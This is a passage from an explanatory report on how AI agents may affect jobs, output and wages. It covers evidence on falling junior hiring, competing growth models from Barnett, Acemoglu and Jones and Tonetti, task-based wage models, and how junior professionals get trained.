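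The Danish comparison has limits. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the comparison measures adoption by whether a firm encourages its staff to use AI, but people can use a chatbot without encouragement. A firm may also delay hiring because it expects agents to do the work next year. Competition could also reduce hiring at firms that don't use AI. If one accounting firm uses AI to take clients from another, the second may hire fewer trainees.

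In the United States, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with those that didn't, while senior employment changed little. But some firms may have adopted AI because they already planned to manage with fewer juniors. The payroll study found the steepest falls in the West and in states where people use Claude most, but the West differs from other regions in many ways besides Claude use.

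ADP's firm identifiers are anonymous, so researchers can't match its payrolls with records of which firms use AI. The most useful new data would cover all employers and record each worker's age and occupation, each firm's jobs abroad, and when each firm began using AI for particular tasks. The rival explanations predict different patterns in such data.

| Explanation | Pattern that would support it |
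|---|---|
| AI | Junior hiring falls after a firm gives agents junior tasks, compared with similar firms that do so later |
| Interest rates | Firms that borrow heavily cut junior hiring most, and recover as rates fall |
| Overhiring | The deepest cuts come at firms that expanded fastest in 2020–22 |
| Software tax | Losses are limited to development work and largest at firms that lost the biggest deductions |
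| Offshoring | The same firms add people abroad in the occupations they cut at home |
| Weaker education | Recent graduates also lose ground in graduate jobs with little AI exposure |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. A firm under pressure from high interest rates might be quicker to try an AI agent, and AI may encourage offshoring.

### How many jobs might be missing?

Goldman Sachs estimated in June that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by a net figure of about 11,000 jobs a month, Lichtenberg reports. A loss of that size would be hard to see in the monthly payroll figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cut 78,000 jobs from its estimates for September and October when it revised them. Goldman's figure comes from a model, so it depends on an uncertain judgement about what would have happened without AI.

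The payroll study also implies a small total job loss. About 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 held jobs in the two most exposed groups, and the age group made up 7.4% of employment in the closely related Stanford sample. Multiplying these shares by the 21-point difference in growth gives about 0.9% of all jobs over three and a half years. The true loss in this age group is probably smaller, because the calculation double-counts young people who moved to less exposed work and attributes the whole difference to AI. It leaves out any effect on older workers, for whom the study found no comparable decline.

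The effects may be spreading. In August, Goldman called AI's drag on hiring clearly visible but limited to a few industries and workers. By late October, it also saw signs of the drag outside technology, in finance, telecommunications and administrative services, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*.

Many layoffs could also still come later, even though there have been few so far. Goldman found that firms have historically delayed layoffs from automation until downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). While business is good, a firm can keep people whose work an agent could partly do and wait for some of them to leave. When sales fall, it has to cut costs quickly, and those jobs are the easiest to give up. US unemployment is at 4.0%, and American firms haven't yet gone through a downturn with today's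 agents.

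## How much would output grow if remote work were automated?

Agents still can't do most remote work to a professional's standard, so today's small effects are a poor guide to how much output would grow if they could. Estimates of AI's effect on output differ enormously. Barnett's article for Epoch AI concluded that automating all remote work would roughly double US output under pessimistic assumptions, and multiply it by more than ten under assumptions Barnett found more likely. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, calculated in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years.

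Barnett's and Acemoglu's estimates differ partly because Barnett assumes that agents can do all remote work and estimates the effect on output, whereas Acemoglu starts with the savings from early chatbots and estimates how far they would spread in a decade.

### Barnett's model

Barnett uses a standard production function, which relates output to the amounts of two kinds of work:

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

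Y is output, R is remote work, N is all other work, α is the weight of remote work, and A is general productivity. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. If remote work becomes 1% cheaper relative to other work, firms increase their ratio of remote work to other work by σ%.

A, R, N and Y are scaled to equal 1 today, and α is 0.34, Barnett's figure for the share of tasks that people can do remotely. Agents then multiply R. Barnett also assumes that half of the displaced remote workers move to other work, so out of every 100 workers, 17 join the 66 already there, and N rises to 1.26.

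If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1/(0.34/R + 0.66/1.26)

As R grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second doesn't change. Output therefore can't exceed about 1.9 times today's level, however many agents there are. A higher σ gives very different results.

| σ | Output if R rises 100-fold | Output if R rises 1,000-fold | Remote work's share of income at 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
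| 0.5 | 1.9× | 1.9× | 0.6% |
| 1 | 5.6× | 12× | 34% |
| 4 | 26× | 241× | 93% |
| 10 | 31× | 303× | 96% |

The last column shows why σ matters so much. When σ is below 1, remote work becomes so cheap that it earns hardly any of the economy's income, and doing more of it adds little to output. Barnett compares this to farming, which once made up most of the economy and is now 1–2% of American GDP. When σ is above 1, buyers switch to remote work as it gets cheaper, so its share of income grows, as happened with British textiles in the Industrial Revolution.

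For example, a clinic with free, unlimited help with bookings, billing and records can't treat many more patients without more nurses, so σ is low. σ would be higher if many patients were happy to get advice online instead of visiting.

When σ is low, much of the gain comes from displaced workers moving into physical jobs. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 1.5 times today's output if none of them move and 2.3 times if they all do. The higher figure assumes that a former accountant is as productive in a physical job as the people already doing it, which seems optimistic for at least the first few years.

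The 34% is also only a rough guide to α, because it is a share of tasks rather than of output. Labour receives about two-thirds of GDP, and owners of capital receive the rest. If remote tasks earn 34% of wages, they account for about 23% of GDP, and the ceiling if no workers move to other work falls from 1.5 to 1.3.

The model doesn't include a timeline for these changes. If output grew 1.9-fold over ten years, that would add about 6.7% a year to growth from other sources. Over thirty years, it would add 2.2% a year.

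### What is the evidence on σ?

Barnett's first piece of evidence is the pandemic. About a third of American workers moved to working from home, yet GDP fell by only 9.2% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Some of that fall came from people who stopped working altogether. Barnett argues that output should have fallen further if remote work were a poor substitute for in-person work. Fitting the model to these data gives σ = 12.9, although Barnett warns readers to take the figure with "a huge grain of salt".

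More careful studies of working from home also find a σ above 1. *"Potential Capital", Working From Home, and Economic Resilience* (Eberly, Haskel and Mizen, 2021) estimates that output across six rich countries fell by about 13% in the recession, and would have fallen by about 23% if firms had been able to use only their workplaces and not people's homes and home computers. *The Work-from-Home Technology Boon and its Consequences* (Davis, Ghent and Gregory, 2020) estimates that the elasticity of substitution between full days at home and full days at the office is 3.6, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 6.1.

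But these studies measure how well working from home replaces working in an office. An accountant who went home in March 2020 did the same accounts for the same clients, while nurses and lorry drivers carried on as before, so the proportions of accounting, nursing and driving in the economy hardly changed. The model's forecast depends on what happens when there is a hundred times as much accounting and about the same amount of nursing, and the pandemic provides almost no evidence about that. Barnett acknowledges another reading of the data, in which σ is ordinary but people can do far more than a third of tasks remotely. Automation would still have a large effect in that case, because agents could take over more of the economy.

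The second piece of evidence is how easily firms substitute skilled for unskilled workers. *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2024) combined the published estimates and found an average elasticity of substitution of 4, with a lower bound of 2. Three years earlier, the same four economists had estimated a much lower elasticity for the United States, 0.6 to 0.9, in *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2021).

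The reversal seems to come mostly from how the two papers corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish some results and not others. Most studies estimate 1/σ and then invert it. The earlier paper concluded that low values of σ go unpublished, so it revised σ down. The later paper found that published values of 1/σ are too high, which means σ should be revised up. The later paper is the better guide, but an estimate that depends this much on method is a weak basis for a forecast.

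Skill is also only a rough proxy for whether a job can be done remotely. Surgeons are highly skilled but work in person, while many call centre workers have no degree and could work from anywhere. All these estimates also come from fairly small changes in the mix of workers. The formula assumes σ stays constant however lopsided the mix becomes, but a plumbing company's second dispatcher is probably more useful than its hundredth.

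Barnett treats a σ of 0.5 as a pessimistic lower bound, taking the value from studies of how far people substitute other goods for food. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, growth economists at Stanford, use 0.3 in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They base this on studies of substitution between capital and labour, which mostly find values below 1, and on what happened to computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, as expected when σ is below 1.

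The computer evidence is the most relevant because it concerns an enormous fall in the price of something digital. But until recently computers needed a person to operate them, and agents remove that limit, which weakens the comparison. Values of σ below 1 still seem more plausible than 10 for the first decade or so, because people with free accounting and software still need food, housing and medical care. Over a longer period people can change what they buy and how they live, so σ could rise.

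### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu's method relies on Hulten's theorem. If a task accounts for 2% of the economy's costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy saves 0.2% of its costs, and can produce about 0.2% more with the same resources. This extra output is a gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. For AI as a whole,

gain in TFP = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

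Acemoglu took the share of tasks exposed to AI, about 19.9%, from the scores in *GPTs are GPTs*. Neil Thompson's research on computer vision suggested that about 23% of exposed tasks would be worth automating within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. For the saving, Acemoglu averaged two early chatbot studies, of customer support and of professional writing, to get 27% of labour costs. Labour is a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4%. The multiplication is then

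0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

or 0.66% over ten years, about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the early studies covered tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success.

The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are based on the chatbots of 2023. The table repeats the calculation for agents that can do every remote task. In the earlier example of an eight-hour task, an agent that succeeded 99.4% of the time cut the expected cost by 83%, from $480 to about $83. The adoption rates are illustrative.

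| Input | Acemoglu | Reliable agents, half adopted | Reliable agents, fully adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could do | 19.9% | 34% | 34% |
| Share of those automated in ten years | 23% | 50% | 100% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 83% | 83% |
| Saving in total cost | 14.4% | 44% | 44% |
| Gain in TFP over ten years | 0.66% | 7.5% | 15% |
| Gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.7 points | 1.4 points |

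The same formula now gives up to 23 times as much, so Acemoglu and the optimists disagree mostly about what agents will be able to do and how fast firms will adopt them. Less drastic changes also raise the estimate substantially. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and got 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times the original.

Even the last column is far below the 90% increase in Barnett's pessimistic case. Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes. It includes the saving on work that firms already pay for, but leaves out the extra work they would commission once it cost a sixth as much. A small company that can't afford a lawyer to read its contracts might have an agent read them all.

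### Weak links

In Jones and Tonetti's model, even perfect automation produces only small gains. They treat every task in production as essential, so output depends most on the scarcest tasks, which economists call weak links. For example, a builder who gets free architectural drawings can't finish more houses if the electricians are fully booked.

Suppose that tasks accounting for a share s of GDP become unlimited and free, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

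(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of GDP. With σ = 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2%. With σ = 0.3, the gain would be less than 1%. Jones and Tonetti then apply the formula to all cognitive work, which they assume accounts for half of labour income, or a third of GDP.

| σ | Effect of unlimited free cognitive work |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.19× |
| 0.5 | 1.5× |
| 0.75 | 3.4× |

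This is Barnett's model with unlimited R and no displaced workers changing jobs, so the two sides disagree less about theory than their headlines suggest. If half of the displaced workers changed jobs, as Barnett assumes, output at σ = 0.3 would be about 1.5 times today's instead of 1.19. It seems wrong to assume that none of the tens of millions of displaced workers would produce anything.

Weak links can also disappear over time as machines take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but had kept improving the machines for tasks already automated, their later TFP growth would have been 87% lower. Better machines help most when they spread to tasks that people used to do. By the same logic, robots that could wire a house might add more to output than a tenfold improvement in agents that already do the drawings.

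The 87% is less certain than the formula. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks industries had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". In their main estimate, machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation happened at half the speed ChatGPT reported, that figure falls to 0.1.

### Why hard-to-automate services get more expensive

Weak links also affect prices. The economist William Baumol pointed out that services whose productivity barely improves grow more expensive relative to everything else. A nurse can care for only so many patients at once, but a hospital has to offer pay that competes with other jobs. As goods get cheaper, people spend more of their income on care, teaching and repairs.

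Growth slows as remote work's share of spending falls, because each activity counts in GDP according to how much people spend on it. If productivity rises by 20% a year in remote work and 1% a year in everything else, the economy grows by about 7.5% a year when remote work is 34% of spending. Once remote work has become so cheap that it is only 5% of spending, growth falls to about 2% a year, even though agents are improving as fast as before.

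Jones and Tonetti work out the extreme case, in which machines can do an unlimited amount of 95% of tasks but can never do the other 5%. Their examples of lasting human work include running a kindergarten and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, output rises about 3.6-fold. After that, it can grow only as fast as people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

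Economists who include this effect get moderate estimates. Karger and colleagues cite work by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, who allowed for differences in AI use between industries and estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth.

Baumol's effect depends on people continuing to want the expensive service. It would be weaker if they replaced some clinic visits with an agent's advice, or some classroom hours with an agent's tutoring, and weaker still if robots improved.

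### Chips and electricity

Agents also need hardware, and Barnett assumes that each digital worker needs 10^14 calculations per second. Ten billion of them would need the equivalent of about 250 million of Nvidia's H100 chips running at maximum efficiency, which Barnett thought achievable in the early 2030s. If 34% of the work in America's 160 million payroll jobs is remote, ten billion digital workers would amount to about 180 for each person they replace.

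An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 250 million of them would need 175 gigawatts, more than a third of average US electricity use, before counting cooling. Newer chips do more computing per watt, but chips rarely run at maximum efficiency, and Barnett assumes each one can do the work of 40 full-time workers. If a capable agent needs ten times as much computing as Barnett assumes, the number of chips and the electricity required would also be ten times higher.

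Whether chips are the main limit depends on σ again. In Barnett's model, the value of an additional hour of remote work, compared with today, is

(Y/R)^(1/σ)

If R rose a hundredfold, with σ = 0.5, an extra hour of remote work would be worth about 1/2,800 of what it is worth now. Companies would build data centres to supply that hour only if agents cost even less. Demand would therefore limit the use of agents long before the supply of chips did. If agents cost a tenth of today's wages, firms would want only about five times as much remote work as they use now, and output would be about 1.7 times today's.

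With σ = 10, the additional hour is still worth 89% of today's wage after the hundredfold increase. Firms would then use every available chip, and output would depend on how fast chipmakers and power companies could add capacity. The main limits are therefore compute and energy in Barnett's optimistic case and weak links in the pessimistic one.

Agents are not yet cheap enough for either. Fable 5's budget on the Remote Labor Index was up to three-quarters of the median professional's fee, so clients have little reason to order a hundred times as much work.

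### If agents also speed up research

All the estimates so far describe a one-off gain. Agents that do research could raise the growth rate itself, because a better battery or drug raises output without more workers. Higher output then pays for more chips and research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Acemoglu's paper for claiming to cover AI's whole effect on the economy while dismissing this channel in a sentence. According to the post, even a modest shift towards research that uses more computing could double productivity growth.

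Some economists think growth could become explosive, which usually means more than 30% a year. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu found that standard growth models consistently predict this if AI can replace people in most or all tasks. In those models, growth was slow in the past partly because the number of researchers couldn't rise much faster than the population, whereas a firm can add digital researchers as fast as it can buy chips. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless see only about a 50% chance of explosive growth this century if such AI arrives, because regulation, physical limits or problems in controlling AI could prevent it.

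Jones and Tonetti include automated research in the second half of their paper. Their results depend on a feedback measure, Φ. If total output grows by 1%, research budgets grow too, and the resulting ideas eventually raise output per person by Φ%. With population growth of n, long-run growth in output per person is

Φn/(1 − Φ)

As Φ approaches 1, growth becomes very fast, and above 1 it explodes. Φ is higher when machines improve quickly, and lower when ideas get harder to find and when weak links matter more. Jones and Tonetti run the model twice, first with machines improving as they have across American business, then as they have in the computer industry.

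| | Like past business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth in 2030 | Close to today's 2% | 6.1% |
| Growth in 2040 | Slightly above 2% | 9.6% |
| Later | 2.5% in 2075 | Explosion around 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In the first case, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, growth reaches 6% by 2030, which would be extraordinary for a rich country, and the weak-link model produces this without assuming that agents will be better than any earlier computer. The second case is usually described as slow because the explosion takes decades even though Φ is far above 1.

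Critics think the model is too cautious. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario it attributes to Jones, mainly because it forecasts earlier automation. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces much of the wider disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links. The model does base its pace of automation on the history of either all business or computers, and neither history includes machines that could do most of a researcher's job.

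The main reply is that research has weak links of its own. An agent can propose a thousand drugs in an afternoon, but it can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for two years. Jones (2026) makes a similar point about judgement in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*: computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Agents could take over that decision too, so the physical delays seem likely to remain an obstacle for longer.

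*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes several models in which the steps that are hardest to improve keep growth bounded. It also describes a 2026 model in which growth can still explode despite such bottlenecks if the remaining tasks are automated quickly enough.

Direct evidence of feedback comes mostly from AI research, where METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks. AI research is only one field, and computers can run its experiments and often check the results, whereas chemists and doctors have to wait for materials to react or patients to respond.

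History partly supports the sceptics. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, antibiotics and the internet arrived. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones as observing that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, with no lasting change in growth. But steady growth so far doesn't rule out a later acceleration. In Jones and Tonetti's slower case, an economy that will eventually automate everything grows at nearly the same rate for the next 75 years as one that never will.

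## When agents take over tasks, what happens to jobs and wages?

Output could grow several times over without making most workers better off. Workers' share of the gain depends on which tasks people still do and how many people compete to do them. Economists usually analyse this with a task model, which Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) describe in *Automation and New Tasks*.

Economists distinguish three effects on jobs when agents take over tasks. If agents start to draft a translation agency's translations, they displace the people who used to draft them (the displacement effect). Translation also gets cheaper, so clients order more of it, and the agency needs more people for what agents can't do, such as agreeing a style with the client (the productivity effect). The agency may also create new tasks for people, such as maintaining the glossaries that its agents use (the reinstatement effect).

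Reinstatement always raises the demand for labour, but it may not keep up with displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that US employment grew more slowly over three decades because displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement and productivity growth weakened.

New tasks will help workers less if agents can learn them as quickly as people do. Korinek and Suh (2024) point out in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that new jobs mostly recombine old elementary tasks. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what output you want, writing a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again. People did these things long before language models existed, so a machine that could do them all could do the new job too.

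Firms also have the most to gain from automating jobs that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere. Suppose an agent costs $40 an hour and replaces someone who earns $50 but could earn only $35 in another job. The firm saves $10 an hour and the worker loses $15, so together they are $5 worse off. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2024), Acemoglu and Restrepo find that automation targets such jobs, which makes the wage losses larger.

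### When cheaper work creates jobs

An illustrative example shows how far extra demand can make up for displacement. A service costs 1 per unit, all of it labour, and competition forces firms to pass on any savings. Sales are price^(−ε), where ε is the elasticity of demand: if the price falls by 1%, sales rise by about ε%. If each unit needs labour of ℓ and agents that cost a, employment compared with its starting level is

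ℓ × (ℓ + a)^(−ε)

| Labour per unit | Agent cost per unit | Jobs at ε = 0.5 | Jobs at ε = 1 | Jobs at ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Negligible | −29% | 0 | +41% |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | −87% | −67% | −14% |
| 0 | Any | −100% | −100% | −100% |

When agents halve the labour needed per unit, the price halves too, and jobs grow if sales more than double. In the second row, the price falls to 0.15 of its original level. At ε = 1.5, sales rise 17-fold, but each unit needs only a twentieth of the original labour, so employment still falls.

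The price cannot fall below the cost of the agents, which limits how far sales can grow, but labour per unit can keep falling towards zero. If agents cost 0.10 and ε is 1.5, employment is 8% higher when each unit needs half the original labour, 22% higher when it needs a fifth, and 73% lower when it needs a hundredth. Partial automation can therefore add jobs to an occupation, and nearly complete automation can later remove them. *Automation, Partial and Full* reaches a similar result with a more general production model, in which machines complement people until the machines can do every step of a complex task, and then replace them.

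The example leaves out new tasks, holds wages fixed and assumes that firms pass their savings on to customers through lower prices. If a firm halves the labour needed per unit but keeps its price at 1, it sells no more than before and cuts half its jobs, whatever ε is. Demand may also become less elastic as a service gets cheaper. A small company might pay for monthly accounts instead of annual ones, but it probably has no use for hourly ones.

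### Why a job's other tasks matter

The demand example treats all hours of labour as interchangeable. But in most jobs, one person does several tasks that depend on each other, and doing one badly can spoil the rest. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this kind of production in 1993 and named his model after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Gans and Goldfarb apply Kremer's idea to automation by multiplying together the quality of each task in a job. Imas and a co-author, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, work through the model. A worker divides a fixed number of hours equally among n tasks and does each one better the more time it gets. If a machine takes over k tasks, the worker can spend the freed hours on the others. With the worker's original quality on each task set to 1 and the machine's quality at θ, output is multiplied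 by

θ^k × (n/(n − k))^(n − k)

If a machine takes over one of a job's four tasks and does it as well as the worker did, output rises to 2.4 times its previous level. Even if the machine does the task only half as well, output rises by about a fifth, because the worker does the other three better. This makes the worker more valuable to the firm, so pay usually rises. If the machine does all four tasks, the worker adds nothing.

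The size of these gains depends on the unrealistic assumption that quality keeps rising in proportion to time. An accountant who has four times as long for a client meeting won't make it four times as good. But the direction of the effect seems right for many jobs, so exposure scores, which add up tasks, can overstate displacement.

The number of tasks in a job also affects whether it is worth automating. Suppose that connecting a machine to a firm's systems costs $10 million. The firm saves the workers' entire wages if the machine takes over the last task they still do, but it still needs them if 19 other tasks remain. Imas and a co-author conclude that jobs built around a few tasks are most at risk, and they worry more about lorry drivers than about management consultants.

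One reader of their article replied that jobs with many tasks could disappear abruptly. Firms would have little reason to automate such a job until machines elsewhere could do nearly all of it, so its workers would become more and more valuable until they suddenly weren't. General agents make this more likely, because a firm that has set up an agent for one task can try it on the other 19 at little extra cost.

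### Does AI take the expert tasks or the routine ones?

David Autor and Neil Thompson compared two office jobs that computers changed in opposite ways. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) give these figures for the United States, with hourly pay adjusted for inflation:

| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Pay, 1980 | Pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
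| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did plenty of routine work that computers could do. Computers took over the simpler part of the accounting clerks' work, such as basic bookkeeping, and left the problems that need training to solve. Fewer people were qualified for the job that remained, so it paid more. For inventory clerks, computers took over the harder part, such as computing prices and checking stock against specifications. That left tasks such as counting and shelving goods, which almost anyone can do, so more people could enter the occupation and pay fell.

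Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to identify lost tasks, and measured the expertise each task required by how rare and specialised the words in its description were. Pay rose and employment fell in occupations that lost inexpert tasks, while the reverse happened in those that lost expert tasks. Separately from this effect, occupations whose total number of tasks fell tended to employ fewer people.

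They acknowledge that accounting jobs may also have been lost because productivity rose faster than demand for bookkeeping. Their model rules this out by assuming an elasticity of demand above 1. Weak demand may well have contributed, since a firm needs only one set of books, but it doesn't easily explain why the remaining clerks earned 39% more.

How AI affects workers in an occupation may depend on whether it can work alone. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) cites earlier work by Ide and Eduard Talamàs in which AI that needs a person mostly benefits the least knowledgeable workers, while autonomous AI mostly benefits the most knowledgeable. That would fit the evidence so far. Early chatbots helped beginners most, but young workers have since fared worse in jobs exposed to AI. If an agent handles ordinary customer complaints by itself, only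 the difficult ones are left, and a firm would rather give those to experienced staff.

### What cheap agents could do to pay

All of these models leave some tasks that only people can do. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy where agents can do all work and computing power keeps growing. If an agent can do an hour of an accountant's work equally well for $5, a firm has no reason to pay a person more than $5 for that hour. Pay doesn't fall to zero, because a person who does the hour's work frees $5 of computing for something else. But the cost of computing also limits pay for tasks that firms still leave to people, since firms would automate those tasks too if wages rose above that cost.

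In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income eventually falls towards zero, because computing power grows without limit and the number of people doesn't. That could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 calculations per second for a human brain and about 10^21 for all computers combined, so the computers are equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 people. If a digital worker needs 10^14, as Barnett assumes, they are equivalent to ten million people, still a small fraction of the world's workforce.

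Wages could fall long before machines can do every task. In Korinek and Suh's model, automation lowers wages by pushing people into fewer tasks, while investment in capital such as machines and buildings raises wages by making workers scarcer relative to capital. The table uses their formula and starting values, including an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5.

| Tasks machines can do | Capital | Output | Wages | Labour's share of income |
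|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% (start) | Starting level | – | – | 66% |
| 80% | Unchanged | +31% | −56% | 22% |
| 80% | Doubled | +114% | +19% | 37% |

Korinek and Suh chose the 61% so that the model reproduces labour's present share of income, not as a measure of what AI can do. If capital stays the same, all workers have to compete for the remaining fifth of tasks, and wages fall by more than half even though output grows. If capital doubles, wages rise, but labour's share of income still falls.

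They also simulate this race over time. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. In the simulation closest to agents taking over remote work, machines quickly automate a large share of tasks, perhaps cognitive ones, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse at first, then start rising again around the ninth year, when investment has caught up. These dates depend on the chosen inputs and aren't forecasts. The simulation lets people change tasks instantly, which makes the adjustment look easier than it would be.

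Displaced office workers wouldn't necessarily lower pay in physical jobs. In Barnett's scenario, half of them move into physical jobs, which increases the number of people doing those jobs by 26%. Average pay in physical jobs still rises in that scenario if agents increase the amount of remote work by more than 26%, because each nurse or builder then has more digital work to draw on. But an accountant can't become an electrician in a month, so many newcomers would crowd into jobs that need little training, such as warehouse work, and pay in those jobs could fall. The newcomers may also earn much less than they did in their office jobs.

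Restrepo expects the transition to be smoother if computing power is scarce, because firms then automate each task gradually. If computing power is plentiful and the only limit is what agents are able to do, a breakthrough can automate the last protected task of a group of workers, and their pay drops suddenly. Agents still fail most Remote Labor Index projects even with generous budgets, so ability seems to be the main limit there, which suggests a more abrupt transition.

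A falling labour share matters less to people who own capital. But most workers acquire capital by saving from their wages, and *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) shows that this source of saving disappears if labour income collapses.

### Why human labour might keep its value

Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high after this transition as before it. Some workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. If they could earn more there, a competitive economy would already be organised that way, so they must earn at least as much outside the zone.

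The guarantee covers workers only as a group, so some can still lose. It also starts from an economy with no computing power and no scarce inputs except human skill. Today's workers also use machines, buildings and land, and people in an AI-free zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages after a collapse equal what people would earn with no capital at all. This is consistent with Restrepo's guarantee, but it is 64% below the starting wage.

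Wages can keep rising in Korinek and Suh's model if there are always enough tasks that machines can't do yet. Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as judge and priest. But if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall even with an endless supply of tasks that machines can't do yet, because the shortage holds back the investment that would otherwise support wages.

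Luis Garicano, an economist who studies how firms organise knowledge, thinks that wages depend on what is scarce. According to Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, people with less knowledge than AI become redundant only if three conditions hold together:

- AI can work without a person.
- There is more computing power than work for it to do.
- Finding and defining new work for AI costs at least as much as the work is worth.

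If AI still needs a person for each job and computing is abundant, people's time is the scarce resource and all income goes to labour. Garicano gives the example of radiology. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training as radiologists, yet demand for radiologists and their pay have reached record highs. AI reads some scans well, but real cases vary and somebody has to take responsibility.

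The third condition concerns the cost of turning a vague need into a task an agent can do and checking the result. If an agent's work on a task is worth $50 and preparing and checking it costs $30, firms keep creating tasks until they have used up the spare computing power. Computing then has a price again, and people can earn something by doing work that saves it. This is a good reason to doubt that wages would fall to zero, but they could still fall a long way, because the price of computing could be very low.

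### Who trains the next seniors?

Even if senior staff keep their value, firms still need a supply of new ones. A firm that trains a junior risks losing them to a rival, so it usually wants to recover the cost during the training. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a law firm that bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. The associate accepts lower pay in exchange for learning the profession. If an agent reviews the contracts for a few dollars, the firm loses the income that paid for the training.

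Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, work out when such careers survive by comparing the output of a fully trained person with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e, about 2.7, a career is at least as profitable as it was before AI. For example, if a senior lawyer produces $300 of work an hour and the novice $100, the ratio is 3. If AI improves until a novice has to produce $150 to beat it, the ratio falls to 2, below the threshold. If AI also raises the senior's output to $450, the ratio returns to 3.

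Training can suffer even if the number of junior jobs doesn't fall. In Ide's model, juniors learn by working beside an expert and end up about as skilled as that expert. Suppose the best lawyer in a city trains ten juniors, then needs only five because machines take over the routine work. The other five find jobs with weaker lawyers. Output rises at once, but fewer people learn from the best lawyer, so the next generation is less skilled and growth slows. Those five would be better off paying to stay with the best lawyer, but they have no savings and can't borrow against skills they don't yet have.

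AI could also lead the best lawyers to hire more juniors. A lawyer with ten juniors might need 15 if AI let them handle three times as many cases with half as many juniors on each. Ide thinks the early evidence fits displacement better, but the only evidence of where displaced juniors go is anecdotal reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

The damage depends on what agents can do by the time today's juniors would have become senior. If agents remain good at routine work and poor at judgement, firms could face a shortage of experienced people in ten or fifteen years. If agents can do most senior work by then, the shortage will matter less to firms, but the juniors will have lost the careers they were training for.

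## How fast do forecasters expect the change to come?

Whether today's junior workers will have senior careers depends on how soon the change comes, and forecasters disagree widely about that. Part of the confusion comes from mixing forecasts of what agents will be able to do with forecasts of employment. Someone can expect agents to be able to do nearly all digital labour by 2028 without expecting many job losses before 2040.

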